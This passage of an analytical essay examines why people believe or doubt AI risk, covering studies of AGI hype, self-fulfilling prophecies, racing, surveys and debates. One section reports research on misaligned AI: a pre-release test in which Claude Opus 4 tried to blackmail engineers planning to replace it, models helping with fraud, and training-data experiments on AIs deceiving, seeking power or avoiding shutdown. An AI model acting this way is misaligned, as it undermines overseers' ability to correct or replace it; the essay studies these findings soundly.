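Barkett is careful to say that "the point is not that Altman and Amodei are wrong". The study covers only these two optimists, so it doesn't show whether doubters use the same rhetoric. This limitation is a problem only if someone cites the study as evidence that the optimists are mistaken.

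### Three camps and a missing fourth

Oldenburg and Papyshev come closer to the symmetry principle because they include the critical scholars, whose concern with present-day harm they largely share. They ask the same questions about all three camps: what future each camp wants, whose interests and values it favours, what role it gives to science, and how much room it leaves for human choice. MIRI wants governments to be able to switch off dangerous AI development everywhere. Andreessen trusts markets and treats regulation as an obstacle. DAIR wants the communities that a technology affects to help design it and to be able to refuse it.

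Oldenburg and Papyshev mainly find that all three camps are deterministic, meaning that each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This is an odd use of the word, because it would make almost any urgent warning deterministic. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will kill him unless he takes antibiotics would meet this standard, but the doctor isn't a fatalist.

The evidence is also thin, because the study covers only one text from each camp, and DAIR's mainly describes how it does research rather than making a forecast. An earlier study it cites, by Bakiner, covered 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI law.

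Oldenburg and Papyshev don't apply their four questions to their own position, which they call pragmatism. They want governments to record the harm AI systems cause, try out rules on a small scale and revise them as results come in. This works well if failures are small enough to learn from. They suggest that most AI failures so far have been that small, and they point out that American nuclear regulators improved their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

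MIRI fears a first failure that leaves nobody able to fix it. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge this fear and say that whether the nuclear comparison holds is still in dispute. But their advice is safe only if the comparison holds, which they can't determine by comparing manifestos.

### Assuming that AGI can't be built

Belsunces Gonçalves coined "deep hype" for promises so grand and distant that people can hardly check them. He lists four uncertainties about AGI itself (what it is, what it would do, when it will arrive and how it would make money) and five about its consequences for government, the economy, international rivalry, human survival and ethics. He argues that promoters benefit from all these uncertainties, because a vague promise can attract many kinds of investor and is hard to break.

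Some of the promises he quotes are more specific than this suggests. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In September 2024 Altman said superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and 3,000 days from then is December 2032. Belsunces Gonçalves says such dates often shift with funding cycles and competition, but he doesn't compare the dates with funding rounds.

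His theory also fits almost any statement. He says that hopes attract investors, fears make company leaders look responsible, near dates create urgency, and distant dates postpone disappointment. If anything a company says about AGI would sustain the hype, we can't use its statements to test the theory. He also argues that warnings of extinction reinforce "calls for unregulated progress", yet one of his examples is an article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky demands that we "Shut it All Down". Barkett, by contrast, thinks that Altman and Amodei mention risk only to play it down. Both may be right about different texts, but if so, we can't tell from rhetoric alone whether the companies are exaggerating the danger or understating it.

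The largest problem is that Belsunces Gonçalves assumes AGI is not feasible. He calls its feasibility controversial in one place, but elsewhere says AGI is a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". His analysis of promises and investors doesn't support that claim about machines. He cites researchers who doubt that current methods can lead to AGI, but he doesn't set out their arguments. He treats the doubters as researchers and the believers as producers of fiction, which is the one-sidedness that Bloor complained about. Citing "deep hype" as evidence that AGI is impossible is circular, because he assumed AGI's impossibility in order to call it a fiction.

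"Not feasible" could mean that nobody has built AGI yet, that current methods can't produce it, or that no machine ever could. Results from 2026 bear on these claims differently. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the puzzles in March, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard set-up. The model scored 99.9% with extra software features that OpenAI had designed to help it manage information. The foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

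AI agents did less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

It is reasonable to say that nobody has yet built a machine that does most intellectual work as well as people do. It has become harder to say that current methods can't cope with unfamiliar problems. Whether those methods can lead to AGI is still open, and we can learn very little from the results about whether any machine could ever achieve it. It is also hard to maintain that AGI is both undefined and infeasible, since we can't tell whether something is possible until we know what it is.

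### Arguing about the machines directly

Mueller tries to show that AGI is a myth instead of assuming it. He thinks people who fear AGI are wrong to believe that a machine could have general intelligence, to attribute human desires to machines, and to assume that a cleverer machine would gain unlimited power over the world. The Internet Governance Project introduced an earlier version of his article in *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), but Mueller directs the institute, so it isn't a neutral judge of the article.

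AI could be dangerous even if his objection to general intelligence is right. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, denies that a machine needs general intelligence to match or surpass people. A system that can't make a cup of tea could still be much better than people at hacking, planning and persuasion.

The objection about desires is also limited. A chess program protects its queen without wanting anything, so a machine could resist being switched off without a human-like wish to live. Researchers can test whether a particular system resists shutdown. Mueller's point about power is stronger, because intelligence alone doesn't give a machine control of factories or banks. How much it could do would depend partly on what people had connected it to.

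Mueller's arguments and these replies are both about what machines can do, and the replies don't settle whether he is right. His article isn't a symmetrical study and doesn't need to be one. If his arguments succeed, they show that people are wrong to fear AGI, but calling AGI a myth doesn't make those arguments any stronger.

### An imaginary can come true

Spaceflight was an imaginary. In the late 1920s, small clubs such as Germany's Society for Space Travel promoted it. In the 1950s Wernher von Braun, a former member of the society, presented it to millions of Americans in *Collier's* and on Walt Disney's television programme, and in 1958 the United States founded NASA. In 1920 *The New York Times* had mocked the physicist Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in a vacuum. It printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

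To find out whether a rocket could reach orbit, a reader needed an equation that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published in 1903:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass after burning it)

Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of roughly 9.4 kilometres per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. Burning kerosene with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres per second. A single-stage rocket must therefore weigh about 23 times as much with its fuel as without it, which leaves very little for engines, tanks and passengers. If the rocket drops an empty first stage halfway through this change in speed, the ratio for each stage is only about 5, which engineers can manage. These figures don't depend on von Braun's work with Walt Disney to promote spaceflight.

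Cheap nuclear electricity was part of an imaginary too. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". President Eisenhower was then promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy through his Atoms for Peace programme, which Barkett gives as an example of a vision promoted by a state. Nuclear power now supplies nearly a fifth of American electricity, but utilities still charge customers for how much they use. An engineer could have objected in 1954 that even if the fuel were free, somebody would have to pay for the power stations and wires.

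Both visions had official backing, public enthusiasm and a lot of money. A sociologist who knew only this in 1955 couldn't have said which would come true. Even a single vision can contain some forecasts that have come true and others that haven't. Von Braun also wrote about sending people to Mars, which nobody has done yet.

Belsunces Gonçalves groups AGI with nuclear fusion, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces as technologies that people always present as just out of reach. But some paralysed people have already used brain implants to move a cursor or produce speech. Grander promises about such implants may still fail, and the people making those promises will look much the same whether or not the promises come true.

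The same is true of both sides over AI risk. A historian could call the fear of losing control of AI an imaginary, or the belief that AI will always remain a useful tool, and could be right about both. (Belief in spaceflight also helped to pay for it, but how far a belief can bring about its own truth is a separate question.)

### Whose plans get money and which get ignored

These studies are more useful for showing who decides what to build. Which research gets done depends heavily on the future that funders want or fear. Investors gave OpenAI tens of billions of dollars to pursue its idea of the future. By contrast, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a researcher who knew of no grant offered in 2023 for studying whether AI could be conscious.

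Barkett points out that people in poor countries appear in the essays by Altman and Amodei as beneficiaries, but had no part in writing them. Amodei suggests that AI could help sub-Saharan Africa reach China's current income per person within a decade. He may be right, but people who live there might prefer to start with something else, or want a say in the risks that companies take on their behalf.

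Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people who all say they are working towards AGI may wrongly think they share a goal. Some options also get little attention because they don't fit the goal of AGI. For instance, a hospital that wants help reading scans doesn't need a machine that can also write novels, and may do better with a system its staff can test properly on scans. DAIR adds the option of not building a system at all, which neither Altman nor Andreessen treats as a serious possibility.

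Ideas about AI can also affect which systems governments watch. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that the threshold treats larger models as more dangerous and gives less weight to how people use them. A smaller system that wrongly denies people benefits could do serious harm while falling far below the threshold. But they admit they don't know how such ideas reached the officials who wrote the rules, so they haven't shown that any camp's manifesto influenced the law.

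### The values inside a definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer the most even-handed of these studies. They apply the same analysis to definitions by enthusiasts and by people who fear extinction, and they state their own values, which include democracy and wide participation. They found nine kinds of choice that people make when they define AGI, and the choices lead to very different tests:

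- OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Caring for a relative without pay is valuable, but it might not count.
- Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed asking a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.
- Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed sending a machine into an ordinary American home to make coffee.
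- A group led by Meredith Ringel Morris left physical tasks out altogether, so a machine could meet its definition without being able to pick up a cup.

A machine could pass Suleyman's test and fail Wozniak's. Whoever picks the test decides which abilities matter, and companies will tend to build the abilities that popular tests measure. In 2023, when language models still made frequent mistakes in arithmetic, two prominent researchers wrote that these models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Other researchers thought that arithmetic and logic were essential. The two groups could have agreed about everything the models did and still disagreed about whether to call them AGI.

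Once people have chosen a test, though, whether a machine passes it is a question of fact, and preferring another test doesn't change the result. Scores can still depend on details that aren't clear from the test's name, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 did.

Most of the definitions also treat intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. Bostrom's example is a machine that is extremely good at making paperclips and has no other goal. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that we could instead count the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence, and build machines that can object to bad ones. The usual definition makes it easy to overlook that choice about what to build. But the paperclip machine would be just as dangerous if the new definition no longer counted it as intelligent.

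## Can belief in AI risk make itself true or false?

Belief in AI risk can help make itself true or false, because people act on it and their actions change how dangerous AI is. Beliefs about AI can push companies into a race, enter the text that AI models learn from, and lead people to prevent the harm they fear.

### Prophecies that change the outcome

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the American sociologist Robert Merton imagined a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that changes people's behaviour in a way that "makes the originally false conception come true". Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, doesn't affect its orbit.

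Merton warned that self-fulfilling prophecies produce a "reign of error", because people who believed a rumour that made a bank fail will cite the failure as proof that they were right all along. One way to check whether a belief made itself true is to see what happens where people drop it. White trade unionists in Merton's day excluded Black workers on the grounds that they were strikebreakers, which left many of those workers little choice but to take strikers' jobs. In industries where unions admitted Black workers, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared.

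A prophecy can also prevent what it predicts, as when drivers hear a forecast of traffic jams and stay at home. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy" and mentioned it only in a footnote.

According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), several scholars later rediscovered Merton's idea under other names, including Bloor's collaborator Barnes in 1983. Donald MacKenzie, another Edinburgh sociologist, applied the idea to economics. In *Is Economics Performative?* (2006), he explains that to call economics performative is to say that it affects the world instead of only describing it.

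His main example was the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. When the formula appeared in 1973, prices on the new options exchange in Chicago often differed from the formula's prices. Traders used it to find options that looked cheap or expensive, and their buying and selling moved market prices towards the formula's.

Using a model can also make the world less like the model. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* is named after this effect. In the 1980s, many investors tried to limit their losses with a technique, based on option theory, that required them to sell as prices fell. Their combined selling may have worsened the crash of October 1987, a fall so sudden that it was practically impossible according to the theory.

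These effects have limits. Healy (2006) notes in *MacKenzie's Engine* that MacKenzie rejected as "crude" the claim that any formula would have made itself true if people with enough authority had proposed it. Traders who relied on a wildly wrong formula would have lost money and stopped using it.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy covers only beliefs that start out false. Nobody knows whether AI would be dangerous if no one had ever worried about it, so it is more useful to ask how much a belief raises or lowers the risk.

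### Racing

People who think that AGI is near, and that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive advantage, have a reason to hurry. Their spending then convinces rivals that AGI is near. Merton described the same pattern between two countries that think war is inevitable. Each builds up weapons to defend itself, the other sees this as a threat, and the build-up helps cause the war.

Suppose a company's new model has a 16% chance of causing a serious accident, and every three months of testing halves that chance. If the company thinks its nearest rival is six months behind, it can test for six months and reduce the risk to 4% before release. If it thinks the rival is about to overtake it, it may release the model immediately, with the risk still at 16%. The extra danger comes from what the company believes about its rival, and would be just as large if the rival had given up.

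The United States began building the atomic bomb largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 an Allied mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was far behind, but the American project continued. The belief that Germany was close to a bomb never came true, but it helped bring atomic bombs into existence.

Fear of AI has helped to create some of the companies that now compete to build it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, partly because of concerns about safety. In 2023 Altman gave his opinion, possibly teasing, that Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AGI, had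 done more than anyone else to accelerate it.

But the belief that AI is dangerous can also slow people down, as it did when Amodei and other company heads called for a slower pace in September 2026. Racing to build it depends on also believing that someone else will build it anyway. It is also hard to say how much these beliefs have sped up AI development, since nobody can rerun the past decade without them.

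### What models learn from stories about AI

The effect of text about AI on the models themselves is easier to test. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, which includes film plots, news reports and research papers about machines that deceive people. When a developer later tells the model it is an AI assistant, the model may behave like the AIs in those texts.

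Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than the leading models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). For one version, the researchers filtered out most documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds. For others, they kept those documents and added synthetic ones, making up about 1% of the text, in which an AI has a tempting opportunity to deceive people, gain power or avoid being switched off. The AI takes the opportunity in one set of added documents and declines it in the other.

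The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor either follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the AI's own. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action. "Matched" questions describe situations like those in the added documents, and "new" questions come from textbooks that the researchers did not use for the documents. The last column shows the results after post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

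| Text about AI | Matched questions | New questions | Matched, after post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Hostile AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Hostile AI added only in the last tenth of training | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Training on documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which carried over to new questions and mostly survived post-training. The evidence on hostile text is more mixed. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% might reflect more random choices as much as a shift toward misalignment. The 67% for the model given hostile text late in training is harder to explain that way.

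After post-training, the model that had seen hostile text throughout did better than the one trained on ordinary text (27% against 35%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, some hostile text could make an AI model safer, much as using a financial model can make a market fit that model less well.

None of this shows that warnings about AI make it dangerous. The filter removed fiction, news and praise along with the warnings, so the drop from 45% to 31% can't be attributed to removing warnings alone. On a separate personality test, the filtered model showed more manipulative and callous traits than the one trained on ordinary text. The documents that helped most also discussed the danger openly, since the AI in them often considers the harmful action before rejecting it.

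Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were simple, that they had the resources to train each version only once, and that large companies use more elaborate post-training. Picking an answer to a question is also very different from sabotaging a real project.

Anthropic has made a similar claim about a much larger model. In tests before its release in 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail fictional engineers who planned to replace it. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as saying that the "original source" of this behaviour was internet text that portrays AI as evil. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. They also blame gaps in Anthropic's safety training, which then consisted mostly of conversations and didn't prepare the model to act on its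 own. They think it therefore fell back on what it had learned earlier.

Two of their results fit this explanation. A related model, Claude Sonnet 4, behaved worse when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But that training could have worked even if the explanation is wrong. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the bad behaviour, though they weren't about AI in fiction. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, fictional stories about good AIs had much less effect than documents about specific dangers. Anthropic also has an interest in tracing the behaviour to other people's writing.

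Hostile stories probably don't explain every failure. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models helped with fraud and mislabelled data, which are not standard plots in films about killer robots. The people who write such films also needn't believe in AI risk.

### When people heed the warning

In the 1990s many computer programs stored years as two digits, so "00" could mean 1900 or 2000. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls fears that power and water supplies would fail at midnight on 1 January 2000 and that bank records would vanish. Organizations around the world checked and repaired their systems, and the date passed with only minor problems.

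The forecast "systems will fail in 2000" was mostly wrong, but the warning "systems will fail unless we fix them" could still have been right. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, supported the warning and concluded that the country's spending of about $100 billion had been justified. But the committee had urged people to prepare, so it was judging its own advice.

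A quiet New Year in a well-prepared country is only weak evidence about whether the threat was serious. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that it was. If thorough repairs gave the country a 95% chance of a quiet night under a serious threat, and a quiet night was certain otherwise, her estimate should fall only to about 49%. A quiet night in a country that made no repairs would be much stronger evidence. If a serious threat left that country only a 20% chance of a quiet night, her estimate should fall from 50% to about 17%.

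In *Y2K*, the Australian economist John Quiggin relies on this second kind of evidence. He had argued at the time that most organizations could wait and fix problems as they appeared. Governments had advised travellers to avoid countries such as Italy and Russia, which seemed badly prepared, but little went wrong there either. The senators found this "somewhat surprising". They also reported that tests in late 1999 found that 0.001% of chips built into other equipment failed, compared with earlier projections of 2–3%.

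But these countries had made some preparations. The committee thought outsiders had underestimated how much work the countries did in the last two months of 1999, when they could copy solutions from those that had started earlier. Some simply turned their computers' clocks back. Others may have had failures they didn't report. The committee counted 32 countries that officially recorded no incidents even though reliable news services had reported some.

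Some of the failures were serious. An article in Gulf Times describes a medical screening program that had worked for ten years but began making mistakes in January 2000, so women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The article claims that repairs prevented tens of thousands of failures, which is plausible but doesn't tell us how many would have been costly. Some of the work was clearly necessary, but the evidence suggests that people overestimated the danger from chips and spent too much on minor systems. Quiggin says that hardly anyone carried out a serious evaluation, and that 25 years later few people had changed their minds.

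If AI companies slow down and no catastrophe follows, people will disagree about whether the slowdown prevented one. Those who warned about AI could claim credit even if there was no danger, and doubters could call the precautions a waste of money even if they worked. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing models with and without particular safeguards, and by saying beforehand what they expect to happen where nobody uses those safeguards.

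### Why this is not a genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is a mistake about where a belief came from, but the arguments about racing, training text and prevention concern what a belief causes. If depositors believe a rumour that their bank is failing, they will withdraw their money whether the rumour came from a competitor or from someone misreading a newspaper.

The difference also shows up in how evidence combines. Good measurements of a dam screen off a contractor's warning, but even a perfect audit of Merton's bank would not screen off the rumour:

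P(bank fails | audit and rumour) > P(bank fails | audit)

The rumour still matters because it helped cause the failure. Similarly, an engineer with perfect measurements of an AI model would still want to know whether its developers thought a rival was about to overtake them.

A debunking argument can still succeed against some depositors. The first ones had no good reason to distrust the bank, and learning where the rumour came from should have made them less confident that the bank would fail. A depositor who arrives later and sees a long queue has a strong reason to expect the bank to fail, even if she knows the rumour was false.

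Belief in AI risk can affect that risk only by changing what people do. *Performativity*, a critique of MacKenzie's use of the word, distinguishes causing something from constituting it. Saying "I promise" in the right circumstances constitutes making a promise, but saying that AI is dangerous can make it dangerous only if someone then builds, trains or uses a machine differently. Anyone who claims that the belief fulfils itself therefore has to identify those actions and show that they increase the danger.

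### A danger that people helped to create

A sceptic could accept all this and say that AI is dangerous only because people keep saying so. If she were right, the belief that AI is dangerous would have been false at first but would be true now, just as Merton's depositors really did lose their savings. She would also have conceded that there is a serious chance of catastrophe, which she set out to deny.

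Her best remaining argument is that people should stop issuing warnings. But silence would also prevent anyone from acting on the correct ones, and in Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing text about AI.

People can also limit the effects of a fear without trying to change the fear itself. About 4,000 American banks suspended business in 1933. The government began insuring deposits in 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year. Insurance wasn't the only reason, since many weak banks had already closed, but it gave depositors much less reason to join a run even if they believed a rumour. Inspections might do something similar for companies or countries racing to build AGI, by letting each of them check whether its rivals had slowed down.

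## What is known about why people believe or doubt that AI is dangerous?

Researchers have measured what people believe about AI risk much better than why they believe it. Worried and unworried people differ in what they have read, where they work and how they expect technology to develop. But most studies can't show whether these differences caused the beliefs or resulted from them.

### What AI researchers answer

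AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In the latest survey, run in December 2024 and published by Grace and colleagues in September 2026, just over half of the researchers gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

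The median estimate was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. They answered more than a year and a half before Coxon resigned, so neither his post nor the incidents of summer 2026 can explain their concern.

Respondents were divided on which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic: 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% chose a slower one and 29% chose the current pace.

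The wording of the survey questions changed the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the previous round of the survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. One group gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10% for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause it. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so a disaster from loss of control can't be more likely than one from all causes combined. Perhaps naming a cause made the danger easier to imagine.

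Answers about dates were even more sensitive to wording. In the latest round, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Because AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, wording is the best-established cause in this research, though it may affect only the numbers people write down and not what they believe.

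Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk as their main one, according to Portfolio. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about things that are already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46% had that level of concern about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

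Doubts about current technology might explain why some researchers aren't worried. In the 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The poll had no question about the probability of catastrophe, so its results can't show whether these respondents were the least worried.

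A newer poll suggests that the two views can go together. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Those figures add up to about 116%, so at least about 16% of respondents must have held both views. The poll is too small to show how common this is among researchers in general.

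### Who replies to a survey

Nine out of ten researchers ignored AI Impacts' invitation, and they may differ from those who accepted. In an online discussion of the previous round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how much this could bias the results, and considered a case in which worried researchers were three times as likely as others to reply.

We can apply the same assumption to the latest figures, in which 51 of every 100 respondents gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance and 49 gave it less. If the more worried group was three times as likely to reply as the less worried group, its 51 should count as 17, and the true share among the people invited would be 17 out of 66, or about 26%. If the less worried group was three times as likely to reply, the true share would be about 76%.

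Expert surveys could be biased in either direction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of the questions took a "doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Other sceptics may have done the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may also include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These people might expect great benefits from AI, or they might fear it more because they think it will work.

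Even if the bias were as large as in Christiano's example, a quarter of the researchers invited would give catastrophe at least a 10% chance. That is a lot of people for one small subculture to account for. But the survey doesn't show how the researchers reached their estimates, and some may have picked them up from colleagues or the news.

### Reading, workplace and region

In *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to test whether those who know the vocabulary of AI safety worry more. He found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least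 familiar with such concepts.

Field's result could arise because the arguments are good and doubters haven't heard them. It could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, while those who find the first article silly tend not to read a second. Familiarity with a body of ideas often goes along with belief in it for this reason. People who know a lot about astrology, for example, are probably more likely than average to believe in it. A better test would give experts who are unfamiliar with AI safety the best arguments for and against the danger, and see whether their estimates of the risk rose or fell.

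He also found that experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. This does little to explain the disagreement, since somebody who thinks AI is uncontrollable will naturally think it is dangerous.

Where researchers work seems to matter too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that progress would become explosive, with AI building better AI, which builds still better AI, faster each time. AI Impacts' survey is a poor guide to this difference because it probably includes too few staff from the leading companies, who publish less and less at the venues it draws on.

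Company staff may believe in the scenario because they have seen unreleased models, because their employers' valuations depend on rapid progress, or because people who already expected rapid progress applied for those jobs. Twenty-five interviews aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. Both groups published at the same conferences and had access to the same results, so something other than published evidence must account for at least part of the gap, but nobody has established what.

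### Two months of argument

If people disagree about AI risk because they haven't understood each other, a long and careful discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. For about two months, the participants read background material, answered each other's arguments and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

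| Group | Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned (median) | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical (median) | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The institute found moderate evidence against the idea that participants disagreed because they weren't engaged or didn't understand the other side. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap. Each group put the chance that AI would become very powerful by 2100 at around 90%.

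The two groups came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe outcomes short of extinction. The concerned group's median was then 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. So many of the sceptics thought AI could go badly wrong, but expected this to take much longer. The participants also differed in how much weight they gave to arguments about something unprecedented, compared with the observation that humanity has survived everything so far.

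It isn't surprising that two months changed so little. To move from 0.1% (odds of about 1:999) to 25% (odds of 1:3), a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 333. A written argument is rarely that strong. Someone who shifted that far after a few weeks of discussion would have reason to wonder whether social pressure had moved her.

The experiment therefore weakens the explanation that one side hasn't heard the arguments. It tested what participants understood and expected, but it did not compare people with different friends or funders, who might have shaped participants' starting estimates years earlier.

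The institute has since checked short-term forecasts from a larger tournament it held in 2022 and found that participants had underestimated AI's progress. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. Participants with more accurate short-term forecasts were not clearly more or less worried about extinction, so we can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide which group to believe about the longer term.

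Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel now regularly asks experts and the public for forecasts. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the questions. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. These company heads have the largest financial stake, but they also have the earliest access to new models.

### Where the arguments divide

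In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026 in which scientists, executives and writers talk at length about AI. They used language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and the claims supporting it, including claims the guest seemed to assume without stating. Two people checked 200 of these arguments and found no invented content.

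The researchers found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired these conclusions across speakers and looked for the claims on which each pair disagreed. They classed a disagreement as "root" if settling the others wouldn't resolve it.

| Kind of claim | Share of all claims in the paired arguments | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal (what leads to what) | 29% | 40% |
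| Forecast | 11% | 26% |
| Current fact | 39% | 19% |
| Value | 17% | 11% |

Definitions make up the rest. The speakers spent much of their time on current facts but disagreed about them roughly half as often as that amount of time would suggest. They disagreed more than expected about forecasts and about cause and effect.

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects more capable AI to arrive gradually, with countermeasures developing alongside it. He thinks that if AI systems try to manipulate people, everyone will have a personal AI assistant that blocks these attempts like a spam filter. Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligence permanently to building a perpetual motion machine. He argues that software can't stay free of bugs for a hundred years, and that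 nobody could fix a bug after it had caused extinction.

Koçak and colleagues say they make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. A guest may give listeners reasons that had nothing to do with how he formed his view, and podcast guests are an unusual group. But the study counts against two popular explanations: that one side is ignorant of what AI can do, and that one side just cares less about humanity. If the first were true, the two sides should often disagree about current facts, and if the second were true, they should often disagree about values. Neither kind of disagreement was common, though speakers left more than 40% of their value claims unstated and the models may have missed some.

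The disagreements were concentrated on questions where claims are hardest to check. On those questions, temperament, training and friends have the most room to influence what seems plausible to optimists and pessimists alike.

### A community that recruits and does research

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, gives the most detailed account of how belief in AI risk spreads among people who work on it. They studied four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research on AI safety, and prize competitions. Several of these depend on money from donors connected to effective altruism.

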